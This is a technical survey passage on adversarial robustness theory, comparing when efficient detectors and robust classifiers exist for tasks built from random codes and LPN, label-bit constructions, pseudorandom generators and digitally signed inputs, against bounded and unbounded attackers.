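In Theorem 5.7 of Degwekar and colleagues, a code that looks random contains a secret set of sparse parity checks, each covering only a few positions. Knowing these checks makes robust classification fast.

The task's designer picks n random rows of length m = 8n and n sparse rows with t ones each, where t is an odd number close to √n/3. The designer then disguises each sparse row by adding a random subset of the random rows to it. Together, the random and disguised rows give 2n parity checks. Class 0 contains all strings that pass these checks, and class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped.

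Anyone who knows the sparse rows can classify robustly. On a clean class 0 input, all n sparse checks give 0. On a clean class 1 input they all give 1, because each covers an odd number of positions. Each position almost certainly appears in at most t sparse checks, so √n flips change at most t√n of the results, which is less than n/3. The classifier therefore outputs 0 if fewer than half of the sparse checks give 1, and otherwise outputs 1. (The paper puts the cut-off at n instead of n/2, apparently by mistake, since there are only n sparse checks.)

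A learner can find the code from examples, but the sparse rows remain hidden. A disguised row is a codeword with a few flipped bits, so if LPN is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the 2n checks from random ones. The proof therefore replaces them with random checks. The attacker then flips t random bits of an input. Under the LPN assumption again, an efficient learner cannot distinguish the result from random bits, whichever class the input came from, so it can do no better than guess. Both steps use ordinary LPN without preprocessing, but at a lower noise rate, of order 1/√n.

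A detector avoids this problem because it does not need the sparse rows. The learner runs Gaussian elimination on slightly more than 6n examples, finds 2n checks that define the code, and builds the same kind of detector as before. The sparse rows are used only to prove that the detector works. To turn a class 0 string into a class 1 string, an attacker must change the results of all n sparse checks. Each flip changes at most t of them, so the attacker needs at least n/t flips, which is more than 3√n. The detector is therefore safe against 2√n flips by an unbounded attacker, while no efficient algorithm can learn a classifier that is robust to √n flips.

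This second separation appears only at very large input sizes. With n = 1,000, the formula for t gives sparse checks with nine ones each. A learner can put the columns in random order and simplify the 2,000 checks by Gaussian elimination, which singles out 2,000 of the 8,000 positions. Any sparse check with exactly one 1 among those positions then appears, undisguised, as a row of the result. The chance of this is

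9 × (1/4) × (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.225

so a single run exposes more than 200 of the 1,000 sparse rows. Even one of them is enough to label about 99% of inputs correctly after nine random flips. The chance shrinks as t grows, but slowly. This attack needs something like 2¹¹⁰ runs only when n is about a million and each input is eight million bits long. The task from Theorem 5.6, by contrast, already seems far out of reach at n = 1,000.

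### How well LPN has held up

The security of several encryption schemes depends on LPN or close relatives of it, so cryptographers have looked hard for fast algorithms. At a constant noise rate, they have made little progress since Prange's algorithm of 1962, which *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes as essentially still the best asymptotically, even for random codes. Later refinements have lowered the constant in its exponent from about 0.058 to 0.047 on the hardest inputs. Lowering the exponent in the example by the same proportion would reduce the 2²⁰⁷ guesses to about 2¹⁶⁸, which is still far too many to try.

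Quantum computers would help more, though not enough. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a quantum version of Prange's algorithm that reduces the number of guesses to about its square root, or roughly 2¹⁰⁴ in the example. In *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, Shiu (2026) tries a different quantum method, which is unlikely to recover the secret directly but can produce additional noisy samples. Shiu hopes repeating this could shrink the problem step by step.

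Other algorithms have a smaller exponent but need more data. The 2^(O(n/log n)) algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003 needs about as many noisy bits as it takes steps. An input in this task supplies only 8n. A 2005 variant by Lyubashevsky needs only polynomially many, but its running time is 2^(O(n/log log n)). Researchers still relied on these limits in the second half of 2026. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) uses the 2003 algorithm as its subexponential method for noisy parities, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves LPN at a constant noise rate.

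The AI results of autumn 2026 came close to LPN but did not break it. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that runs in subexponential time, which is still much slower than polynomial time.

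Subexponential algorithms for LPN have existed since 2003, and the separation requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The new algorithms do not obviously solve LPN faster, because the straightforward way to write an LPN problem as 3-SAT needs on the order of n² variables. They are also impractical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

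The refutation does remove some of the supporting evidence, because Bogdanov and colleagues list two results about the difficulty of finding the nearest codeword that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger form of it. The results that assume only P ≠ NP still hold, including one showing that even with preprocessing, no fast algorithm can estimate the distance to the nearest codeword to within a certain constant factor. But that is a worst-case result, and the known reductions from worst-case decoding problems to LPN work only at extreme settings, such as noise rates very close to one half.

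Two other recent attacks exploit structure that a random code does not have. Classic McEliece is an encryption scheme that disguises a specially designed code as a random one. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Classic McEliece* that researchers now estimate that recovering its secret key takes less computation than its designers claimed, although no practical attack exists. Recovering the key means uncovering the hidden design, and the task in Theorem 5.6 has no hidden design to uncover.

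The other attack concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Degwekar and colleagues also built their task from learning with errors, a relative of LPN that uses numbers modulo a large prime instead of bits and is closely tied to lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices. The learning-with-errors version of the task uses an unstructured random matrix, so it belongs to the unstructured category.

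Preprocessing is the part of the assumption that deserves the most doubt. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that a hint can help. Their hint is a collection of sparse parity checks for the code, which may take exponential time to find. Given a damaged codeword, their algorithm flips each bit in turn and tests whether fewer of the sparse checks fail. If so, the bit was probably wrong. With a hint of polynomial length, this corrects a share of errors of order (log n)²/n in polynomial time, compared with (log n)/n for Prange's algorithm without a hint.

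Both shares shrink towards zero as n grows, while the attacker in Theorem 5.6 flips a constant one in eight bits. At a constant share, the new algorithm's running time is exponential again. Its guarantee also requires every nonzero codeword to have between about 44% and 56% ones, but in a code with m = 8n the range is roughly 30% to 70%.

Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that for most codes, no algorithm of the same general type can do substantially better. The proof covers every method that counts how many of a polynomial number of parity checks fail and compares the count with a cut-off, as well as some more complicated rules based on the same count. It does not cover methods that take a weighted vote among many such comparisons, as a small neural network given parity checks could. They note that nobody can currently rule out that a polynomial-size program of this kind decodes every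 linear code. If one did so at a noise rate of one in eight, the task in Theorem 5.6 would have a fast robust classifier, although finding it might still take exponential time.

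## Tasks where detection is as hard as classification

Some tasks have neither a fast robust classifier nor a fast detector. In the random-code task, detection is easy because an attacker needs thousands of flips to turn one clean input into another. But in several other tasks that theorists built to have no fast robust classifier, one small change produces an input that no fast program can tell from a clean member of the wrong class. A short direct argument shows that these tasks have no fast detector, which Tramèr's theorem cannot establish.

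### A label in one coordinate

In these tasks, one coordinate of each input contains the label, and the other coordinates encode the same label in a form that is computationally hard to decode. A program can classify clean inputs by reading the label coordinate. If an attacker overwrites that coordinate, the program can recover the label only by decoding the others.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, built the first task of this kind from real-valued inputs. They started with a normal distribution (a bell curve) in d dimensions and picked a few secret directions. Along those directions, they replaced the bell curve with one of two spiky distributions, one for each class. Both match the bell curve's mean, variance and higher moments up to a high order, but their spikes are in different places. A program given the secret directions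 can identify the class even after a sizeable change to the input. To a program without them, both classes look like the same normal distribution. The inputs also have an added coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1.

The hardness proof by Bubeck and colleagues covers learners that query averages over each class and receive slightly inaccurate answers. Most standard training methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Any such learner needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, although a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information. The proof does not cover Gaussian elimination. Bubeck and colleagues note that the only known problems with both this kind of hardness and a fast solution involve linear equations over finite fields, an exception that the learner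 in the random-code task relied on.

The result covers attackers with a radius above ρ, but classification becomes hard at ρ/2, where an attacker can move the added coordinate to the midpoint from either side. Detection becomes hard at ρ. Below that radius, an attacker can't change 0 into ρ, so a detector can reject any input whose added coordinate is not exactly 0 or ρ. At ρ, the attacker can make that change, and the detector has to use the other coordinates to work out which class the input came from. The two thresholds differ by a factor of two, as in Tramèr's equivalence theorem.

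In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved hardness against all fast algorithms by adding a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator is a fast algorithm G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. In their first task, class 0 consists of n coin flips and class 1 of n-bit outputs of G from seeds of n/2 bits. No coordinate gives the label, so fast algorithms fail to classify even without an attacker. But G has at most 2^(n/2) outputs, and nearly all n-bit strings differ from every output in more than a tenth of their bits. An algorithm with unlimited time can therefore detect changes of up to n/10 bits and correct up to n/20.

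Suppose each class 0 input is a 0 followed by random bits, and each class 1 input is a 1 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator on a random seed. Clean inputs are easy to classify because the first bit is the label. An attacker who flips the first bit of a class 0 input produces a 1 followed by random bits. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no fast program can tell this from a clean class 1 input.

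Bubeck and colleagues used the label bit in a second task, whose generator has a trapdoor. The generator uses a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows the primes can recognise its outputs. They meant this to show that a fast robust classifier can exist even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. But Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the check starts from the seed, which is part of the input, so an attacker can spoil the check by flipping bits of the seed. Trying every possible repair is fast only if the number of flips is constant. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) acknowledge the problem in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* and adopt the suggested remedy of wrapping the string in an error-correcting code. Robust classification and detection are then both fast for anyone who knows the primes, but an efficient learner without them can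 achieve neither.

### When an attacker can imitate clean data

The same argument rules out detection in all these tasks. Let x₀ and x₁ be random clean inputs from class 0 and class 1. Suppose an efficient program P changes any input by at most ε, and P(x₀) is computationally indistinguishable from x₁. Then every efficient detector g satisfies

Pr[ g(x₁) ≠ 1 ] + Pr[ g(x̂) = 1 for some x̂ with d(x₀, x̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − negl(n)

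The first term is the clean error on class 1, and the second is a lower bound on the robust error on class 0.

The proof uses the detector itself as a test for telling the two distributions apart:

1. Let a be the probability that g outputs 1 on a clean class 1 input. The clean error on class 1 is then 1 − a.
2. Since g is efficient, it must output 1 on P(x₀) with probability at least a − negl(n). Otherwise the test "does g output 1?" would distinguish P(x₀) from x₁.
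3. P(x₀) lies within ε of a class 0 input, so whenever g outputs 1 on it, g makes an error. The robust error on class 0 is therefore at least a − negl(n).

Adding 1 − a and a − negl(n) gives the bound.

For example, a detector that correctly labels 99% of clean class 1 inputs also labels about 99% of the imitations as class 1. To reduce the share of imitations labeled as class 1 to 10%, it would have to reject or mislabel about 90% of clean class 1 inputs. If the two classes are equally common, its robust risk with detection is at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount. A program that always outputs 1 has a risk of 1/2, so the option to reject lowers the risk by at most a negligible amount.

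P does not depend on g, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the defence. The proof also covers imperfect imitation. If the best efficient test distinguishes P(x₀) from x₁ with advantage δ, the two errors add up to at least 1 − δ. For detectors learned from examples, the condition is that no efficient learner can tell the two distributions apart given the same examples.

### A hard task without cryptography

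Degwekar and colleagues also built a label-bit task that needs no cryptographic assumption. It uses a function h that assigns one bit to each n-bit string z. No fast program can predict h(z) for a random z noticeably better than by guessing. Such functions exist because functions far outnumber fast programs, and one chosen at random has a good chance of being hard enough to predict.

The task also uses an error-correcting code with a fast decoder. Encode turns n + 1 bits into m bits, where m is proportional to n, and the decoder can correct up to m/8 flips. An input of class b is

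(b, Encode(z, h(z) ⊕ b))

where z is random and ⊕ is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. Class 0 inputs thus contain h(z) in encoded form, and class 1 inputs contain the opposite bit.

Suppose that z = 01 and h(01) = 1. The class 0 input is (0, Encode(011)) and the class 1 input is (1, Encode(010)). An attacker who flips the first bit of the class 0 input produces (1, Encode(011)). The encoded part is still a valid codeword, so no parity check fails. The only sign of tampering is that the last bit of the encoded message equals h(01), when in a class 1 input it should be the opposite. A detector cannot check this without computing h(01).

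A slow program can store all 2ⁿ values of h in a table. To classify robustly, it ignores the label bit, decodes the rest and compares the last bit of the message with h(z). This works for up to m/8 flips. A slow detector can reject everything except exact clean inputs. Since the code corrects m/8 flips, inputs from different classes differ in more than m/4 bits, so this detector is safe at radius m/4. So with unlimited time, both tasks are solvable at the radii that Tramèr's theorem pairs.

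Fast classifiers fail once the attacker sets the label bit to 0 in every input, because working out b from z and h(z) ⊕ b amounts to predicting h(z). For detectors, let P flip the label bit. The lemma applies if no fast test can tell an attacked class 0 input from a clean class 1 input:

(1, Encode(z, h(z))) ≈ (1, Encode(z, h(z) ⊕ 1))

Suppose a fast test T outputs 1 with probability p on the left-hand input and with a smaller probability q on the right-hand one. Then a fast program could predict h(z) from z as follows:

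1. Choose a random bit r and run T on (1, Encode(z, r)).
2. If T outputs 1, guess that h(z) = r. Otherwise guess the opposite bit.

Half the time r equals h(z), and the guess is right with probability p. The other half of the time it is right with probability 1 − q. The overall chance of success is

p/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

No fast program predicts h(z) noticeably better than guessing, so p − q must be negligible. (If q is larger than p, reversing the guess gives the same result.) By the lemma, every fast detector has robust risk of at least about 1/2, even at radius 1.

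It makes sense that this task has no efficient detector. Its hardness doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, so an efficient detector would unconditionally separate detection from classification and therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

The task has one unnatural feature: producing the inputs requires computing h, which is slow. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this with a one-way permutation, a function π that shuffles the n-bit strings and is fast to compute but hard to invert. They replace h(z) with a bit k(z) that is hard to predict from π(z), so that the inputs become

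(b, Encode(π(z), k(z) ⊕ b))

Anyone can produce these quickly by picking z first. The proof is the same, except that a successful test would now predict k(z) from π(z).

### Turning a detector into a classifier with one run

For the task with h, there is even an efficient conversion of the kind that Tramèr considered implausible in general. Given a detector g that works at radius 1, a classifier can proceed as follows:

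1. Drop the label bit, decode the rest and encode the result again. This undoes up to m/8 flips.
2. Put a 1 in front and run g. If g outputs 1, output 1. Otherwise output 0.

If the original input came from class 1, g receives the clean input. If it came from class 0, g receives the clean input with its label bit flipped, and a robust detector either rejects this or labels it 0. The classifier can fail only where g fails, so its robust risk at radius m/8 is at most DetRisk(g, 1).

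Tramèr's conversion searches every string near the input, while this one needs to check only one candidate because the decoder repairs everything except the label bit. More generally, any fast method that narrows the possible clean inputs to a short list turns a fast detector into a fast robust classifier, which runs the detector on each candidate. Detection can therefore be computationally easier than classification only when no fast method can produce such a list. Random codes meet this condition only because they have no known fast decoder.

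The one-run conversion also works for functions that are hard to learn but not completely unpredictable. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, proved that robust learning is hard if any ordinary learning problem is hard, even when the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. This assumption is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, which most of cryptography needs. (They use a different definition of robustness, in which a classifier must match the true labelling function at every changed point.)

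Detectors can also be hard to learn. Consider a task whose inputs are (k(z), Encode(z)), where k is a function that is hard to learn. Anyone with ordinary examples of k can turn them into examples of this task. If an efficient algorithm could learn a detector from those examples, running the detector on (1, Encode(z)) would reveal k(z) for most new strings z. The detector must therefore be as hard to learn as k.

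### Noise in the clean data

The fast detector for the random-code task relies on clean inputs being exact codewords. Suppose instead that random noise has already flipped some bits of each clean input before the attacker sees it. If the noise flips a constant share of the bits and LPN with preprocessing is hard, no fast program can label even the clean inputs. Adding a label bit makes them easy to label again:

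- Class 0: (0, c + e)
- Class 1: (1, c + e + **1**)

Here c is a random codeword, as before, but e is now the noise.

An attacker who flips the label bit of a class 0 input produces (1, c + e). The proof for the noiseless task showed that no fast program can distinguish either c + e or c + e + **1** from random bits. So no fast program can distinguish the attacked input from a clean class 1 input, and the lemma rules out every fast detector at radius 1. Without the noise, a detector could catch the flip by computing the class from the parity checks and rejecting any input whose label bit disagreed, but the noise makes a typical check give a random result even on clean inputs.

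Detection is still possible with unlimited time. For n = 1,000, the noiseless classes are about 2,360 flips apart. If the noise flips exactly 800 bits, an attacker needs about 760 more flips to turn a clean input of one class into a plausible input of the other. A slow detector can withstand almost that many flips and a slow classifier about half as many, while fast detectors and fast classifiers both fail after a single flip.

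Smaller amounts of noise do less damage. The detector does not have to correct the attacker's flips, only to recognise inputs with no more than the usual noise. It can run Prange's algorithm for 20 times the expected number of guesses, and reject the input if no codeword of either class turns up within the usual distance. If one does, it accepts only if the codeword's class matches the label bit. For n = 1,000, the cost rises steeply with the noise:

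| Bits flipped by noise in each clean input | Expected number of guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 100 | about 700,000 |
| 400 | about 2⁷⁹ |
| 800 | about 2¹⁶³ |

Detection thus remains easier than classification when there is a little noise. With 10 noisy bits, detection still takes little computation, while a classifier that has to cope with 1,000 further flips needs more than 2²⁰⁰ guesses by the same method. Prange's algorithm stops being fast above a noise rate of order (log n)/n. Above that rate, the best algorithms listed in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) for a modest number of noisy bits take time 2^(O(ηn)), where η is the share of flipped bits. At η = 1/√n, which is about 250 bits in the example, this is already more than polynomial.

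Aggarwal and colleagues also provide some evidence that LPN is hard at such low noise. They show that a fast LPN solver at this noise level would yield a pair of fast algorithms such that, for every code, either the first could remove random noise from its codewords or the second could tell noisy codewords of the dual code (the code made up of its parity checks) from random bits. They concede that assuming no such pair exists is non-standard, and that they know of no independent study of this assumption. The result is about LPN without preprocessing, so it suggests that a detector would be hard to find, not that none exists.

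Noise makes training harder too. Gaussian elimination no longer recovers the code from examples, so even with 10 noisy bits the detector above has to get the table A from another source. Exact codewords are an unusually favourable case for detection because most real measurements contain some noise.

### What a detector needs

Detection at radius ε requires clean data that an attacker with that radius cannot imitate. Classification at radius ε/2 requires that a program can still recover the label after the input is changed. Noiseless random codewords meet the first requirement, but if LPN with preprocessing is hard, no fast program can recover their labels from changed inputs. The label-coordinate tasks meet neither requirement, because the only evidence of tampering is a mismatch between the label coordinate and the rest of the input, and finding that mismatch requires recovering the label.

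Protecting the label coordinate does not produce a gap either. If the designer put b inside the encoded message, an attacker could no longer change b with one flip, but a classifier could decode the message and read b. A gap requires spreading the label widely enough that an attacker cannot replace it, in a form that fast programs can read from clean inputs but not from damaged ones.

Even if no attack satisfies the lemma's condition, an efficient detector may not exist. Suppose we add a marker bit to each input of the task with h, repeated so often that the attacker cannot change its majority value. The marker is 1 in half of class 1 inputs but only a quarter of class 0 inputs. A fast test can now use the marker to help distinguish attacked class 0 inputs from clean class 1 inputs, so the imitation is no longer perfect. But when the attacker flips the label bit, the test's advantage is only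 about 1/4. The two errors in the lemma therefore add up to at least about 3/4, and every fast detector has a robust risk of at least about 3/8, while a slow detector makes no errors.

The best attack may also depend on the detector, a possibility Degwekar and colleagues consider for classifiers. If every fast classifier has its own fast attack, a standard argument from game theory shows that, for each time limit, one attack works against all classifiers within that limit. But that attack may need more time than the classifiers, so there may be no single polynomial-time attack that defeats all polynomial-time classifiers. Similarly, each detector could have a fast attack that fools it, even if no single fast attack imitates clean data well enough to fool them all.

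## Signed inputs: detection against attackers with limited computation

The label-coordinate tasks have no fast detector because a fast program cannot check whether the label still matches the rest of the input. A digital signature, which is a short string computed from a message and a secret key, makes that check fast. Anyone with the matching verification key can test it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2020) uses signatures to build a detector that no efficient attacker can fool. An attacker with unlimited time can still fool the detector, because every message has a valid signature that an exhaustive search will find.

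The detector needs only a one-time signature scheme. Such a scheme is secure if every efficient attacker, after seeing a valid signature on one message of their choice, has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message (a forgery). Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are fast to compute but hard to invert.

### A game for limited attackers

DetRisk counts an error whenever a damaging change exists, even if nobody could ever find it. Garg and colleagues instead define risk through a game, as cryptographers usually do:

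1. A referee draws training examples, trains a program g on them, and draws a fresh clean input x with label y.
2. The attacker receives x and y. It may run g on any inputs it likes and draw more examples from the same source.
3. The attacker outputs an input x̂. If x̂ = x, the attacker wins if g(x) ≠ y. Otherwise, it wins if x̂ is within ε of x and g gives x̂ a wrong label. If g rejects a changed input, the attacker loses.

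The computational risk of g is at most R if every polynomial-size attacker wins with probability at most R + negl(n). An attacker with unlimited computation has a best chance of winning of exactly DetRisk(g, ε). The referee's steps are efficient, so anyone who claims to have an attack can prove it by playing the game.

### Signing every input

Construction 7 takes any classification task and any classifier h for it. The classifier may be easy to fool, and α is its risk on clean inputs. Each input of the new task has three parts:

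(x, σ, Encode(vk))

To produce one, the data source draws x and its label y from the old task and generates a fresh pair of keys. It signs x with the secret key, which gives σ, and attaches the verification key vk, protected by an error-correcting code. The label is still y. The detector then works as follows:

1. Decode the third part to recover vk.
2. Check whether σ is a valid signature on x under vk. If not, reject the input.
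3. Otherwise output h(x).

One key pair for all inputs would be simpler, but the detector would then need a verification key that it could not learn from examples. If learners could receive such outside information, they could also receive a robust classifier. In addition, with a single pair, only the holder of the secret key could generate examples.

Fresh keys solve both problems, but on their own they would let an attacker replace vk with its own key and then sign anything. The error-correcting code prevents this. If it can correct up to t flipped bits, an attacker who flips at most t bits cannot change the decoded key.

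By Theorem 8, the detector's computational risk at radius t is at most α. To see why, suppose an efficient attacker changes (x, σ) to (x′, σ′), possibly also damages the key, and gets a wrong label. The decoded key is still vk, so σ′ must be a valid signature on x′ under vk. If x′ = x, the detector outputs h(x), which is wrong on only a fraction α of clean inputs. If x′ ≠ x, the attacker has forged a signature, which can happen only with negligible probability. The detector contains no secrets, so publishing its code does not help the attacker.

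An unbounded attacker can pick an x′ within b flips of x that h mislabels and try every string of the signature's length ℓ until one passes. This changes at most b + ℓ bits, so

DetRisk(g, b + ℓ) ≥ RobRisk(h, b)

In the paper, t grows in proportion to n, while ℓ grows only as a power of log n. Such short signatures make the gap between the two kinds of attacker look as large as possible, but they are not very secure. If ℓ = (log₂ n)², the search takes at most n^(log₂ n) tries, which is only slightly more than polynomial. The paper therefore has to assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Signatures of about √n bits would need only ordinary one-way functions and would still be much shorter than t for large n.

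### One signed bit

A very simple case of Construction 7 shows that detection can be possible when reliable classification is not. Let x be the label bit y followed by random padding, and let h read the first bit. An attacker replaces the label bit and the signature with random bits. The padding and the key do not depend on y, so the altered input contains no information about the original label. Every classifier is therefore wrong half the time, however long it runs. The attack changes at most 1 + ℓ bits and requires no computation beyond generating random bits.

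The detector, by contrast, rejects these inputs unless the random bits happen to form a valid signature, which is unlikely. It also withstands every other efficient attack that flips up to t bits.

One example is the signature scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979. It uses a one-way function f from 128-bit strings to 128-bit strings. The data source picks two random strings s₀ and s₁ and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁) as the verification key. The signature on the bit y is s_y, and anyone can check it by applying f. An attacker would have to invert f to sign the opposite bit.

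Leave out the padding and repeat each of the key's 256 bits 517 times, so that a majority vote corrects up to 258 flips. An input then has 132,481 bits:

| Part of the input | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Label y | 1 |
| Signature s_y | 128 |
| Key f(s₀), f(s₁), each bit repeated 517 times | 132,352 |

The attack on classifiers changes at most 129 bits. The detector withstands twice as many changes unless the attacker can find a string that f maps to the other half of the key. If guessing is the best way to invert f, finding such a string takes about 2¹²⁸ tries, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion tries per second.

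This is consistent with Theorem 4, which turns a detector for radius 258 into a classifier for radius 129. The theorem guarantees only that the classifier's robust risk is at most DetRisk(g, 258), which is 1 here because every clean input is within 129 flips of another input that the detector accepts. That other input has the same key, the opposite bit and that bit's signature. DetRisk includes it even though nobody can find it in practice.

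After the attack, Theorem 4's classifier would find two accepted inputs within 129 flips, one labelled 0 with signature s₀ and one labelled 1 with signature s₁. Both signatures are valid, so the classifier cannot determine which input the data source produced.

### Signing a task that is hard to classify

In the one-bit task, no amount of computation helps a classifier. To get a task that a slow classifier can solve and a fast one cannot, one can sign the inputs of a label-bit task from the previous section:

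(b, Encode(π(z), k(z) ⊕ b))

Here b is the label, π is a one-way permutation, and k(z) is a bit that no fast program can predict from π(z). Without a signature, an attacker can defeat every fast detector by flipping the first bit. If the whole string is signed as in Construction 7, an efficient attacker who flips that bit would also have to forge a signature, so the detector only has to verify the signature and read b.

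Fast classifiers still fail if the attacker overwrites b and the signature with random bits, because they would again have to predict k(z). A slow classifier can decode the string and find z, and with it b, by trying every possibility. If the codes are long enough, this works at half the detector's radius. So if one-way permutations exist, detection is computationally easier than classification against bounded attackers. This result does not require LPN with preprocessing, but unlike the detector for random codes, this one is not safe against unbounded attackers.

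Corollary 9 in the paper also applies Construction 7 to tasks that are hard to classify, but it compares the two kinds of attacker. It says that no efficient learner can find a program for the signed task that withstands unbounded attackers, although a program exists that withstands bounded ones. (The paper says that an unbounded attacker wins almost every time. With two equally common labels, the correct figure is about half the time, because a program that always gives the same answer is right on half the inputs.)

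Whether the corollary covers detectors depends on the underlying task. For the random-code task, a detector can ignore the signature and run the code's parity checks on x, which protects it even against unbounded attackers, so the corollary holds only for programs that must label every input. For a label-bit task, the corollary also holds for detectors, because an unbounded attacker can flip the label bit and sign the result properly, and no fast program can tell this from a clean input of the other class.

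As Tramèr noted, Theorem 4 does not settle whether efficient detectors exist for tasks where classification is hard. They do exist for the tasks with signed inputs if the attacker has limited computation.

A follow-up paper, *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022), describes a task that an efficient learner can solve robustly with far fewer parameters against computationally bounded attackers than against unbounded ones.

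### Classifiers without a reject option

Limits on the attacker's computation can also help classifiers that must always give an answer. Garg and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs in real time. For such cases, their Construction 13 labels each input by whether it carries a valid signature. An input consists of an encoded message x, n copies of one string σ, and an encoded verification key. The string σ is a valid signature on x in class 1 and a random, invalid string in class 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

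An attacker must damage all n copies to make a class 1 input look like class 0, and this takes at least n bit flips. One forged copy is enough to make a class 0 input look like class 1, but an efficient attacker cannot forge one. By Theorem 14, the classifier's computational risk is therefore negligible at a radius proportional to n, while an unbounded attacker can raise its risk to 1/2 by changing only ℓ bits.

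However, the weakness against unbounded attackers comes from the classifier's rule, not the task. A classifier that outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid would be safe even from unbounded attackers, because they would have to alter about n/2 copies to change its answer. So Construction 13 does not show that limiting the attacker's computation makes any task easier to classify. Gluch and colleagues write that the paper builds classifiers that resist polynomial-time attackers even though no classifier resists unbounded ones, which is more than Theorems 8 and 14 prove.

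Coding theory offers better evidence. Against an attacker with unlimited computation, a binary code that carries a useful amount of information can correct errors in fewer than a quarter of its bits. In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert and colleagues correct errors in any share of the bits below one half, provided the attacker's computation is limited. The sender signs each message together with a counter, then encodes the message, counter and signature as one string. The receiver runs a list decoder, an efficient algorithm that returns a short list of all messages whose codewords are close enough to the received string. The receiver then discards messages without a valid signature. Earlier messages may appear on the list with genuine signatures, so the receiver keeps the one with the highest counter.

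This is the short-list method from the previous section, with the signature check as the detector. Micali and colleagues also prove that correction beyond an error rate of a quarter is impossible if the attacker has unlimited computation, the sender has no secret key, or neither side keeps a record between messages.

Inputs to a classifier have no natural order, so a counter makes little sense for them, but the fresh keys of Construction 7 can serve the same purpose. Suppose each input consists of an m-bit codeword, which encodes the label, some random padding and a signature on both, followed by a heavily protected verification key. A fast classifier can list-decode the codeword and keep the candidate whose signature is valid. An attacker with limited computation needs at least about m/2 bit flips to fool this classifier.

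An attacker with unlimited computation needs to change only about m/4 bits. It can sign a message with the opposite label, whose codeword typically differs from the original in half of the bits, and move the input halfway to that codeword. No classifier can then tell which of the two codewords was the original. On this task, limiting the attacker's computation therefore roughly doubles the radius at which classification is possible.

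Detection gains even more because it works as long as the key survives. An attacker can erase the label by replacing the whole codeword with random bits, which takes about m/2 flips, but the detector still rejects the result.

In *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, Silbak and Wichs measure the same imbalance for codes whose symbols come from a large alphabet. Suppose 90% of a codeword's length carries the message. Against unbounded attackers, the best such code detects changes to 10% of the symbols and corrects changes to 5%, the usual factor of two. Against bounded attackers, Silbak and Wichs's codes detect changes to at least 90% of the symbols but correct changes to just under 10%.

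In one version, each symbol carries a piece of the message and a piece of an encoded hash, a short fingerprint of the whole message. To avoid detection, an attacker must either change nearly all the symbols or find another message with the same hash, which is computationally hard. Correction cannot improve as much as detection because an attacker can erase a tenth of the codeword. If the message is too long to fit in the remaining nine tenths, part of it cannot be recovered, like the label in the one-bit task.

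### When limits on the attacker do not help

For some data, efficient attackers are almost as powerful as unbounded ones. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that when an input's n coordinates are independent, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only about √n of them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the attack to every classifier whose clean error is not negligible.

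The attack moves a random input into a chosen set, such as the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. It also defeats detectors, because the chosen set can be the inputs that the detector labels 1. A useful detector must accept many clean inputs and label them 1, so this set is large enough for the attack to reach from almost any class 0 input. The attack does not work on signed inputs because the signature depends on every bit of x, which makes the coordinates far from independent.

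Theorem 18 shows that computational hardness is also necessary. Suppose bounded attackers win the security game with probability at most α and unbounded ones with probability at least β, where β exceeds α by at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. Suppose also that generating the data and measuring distances are efficient. Then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm finds a solution with more than negligible probability.

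The proof expresses attacks as logical formulas. Each formula is constructed by training a program and drawing a clean input, and its solutions are the changes within the radius that fool the program. If α is 1% and β is 50%, at least half of these formulas have a solution, but an efficient algorithm solves only about 1% of them. The proof then combines many formulas into one larger formula, a bundle, which for these values counts as solved if about a quarter of its formulas are solved. A bundle of a thousand formulas almost always has a solution, but no efficient algorithm can solve such bundles reliably. Combining many bundles makes an efficient algorithm's chance of success negligible.

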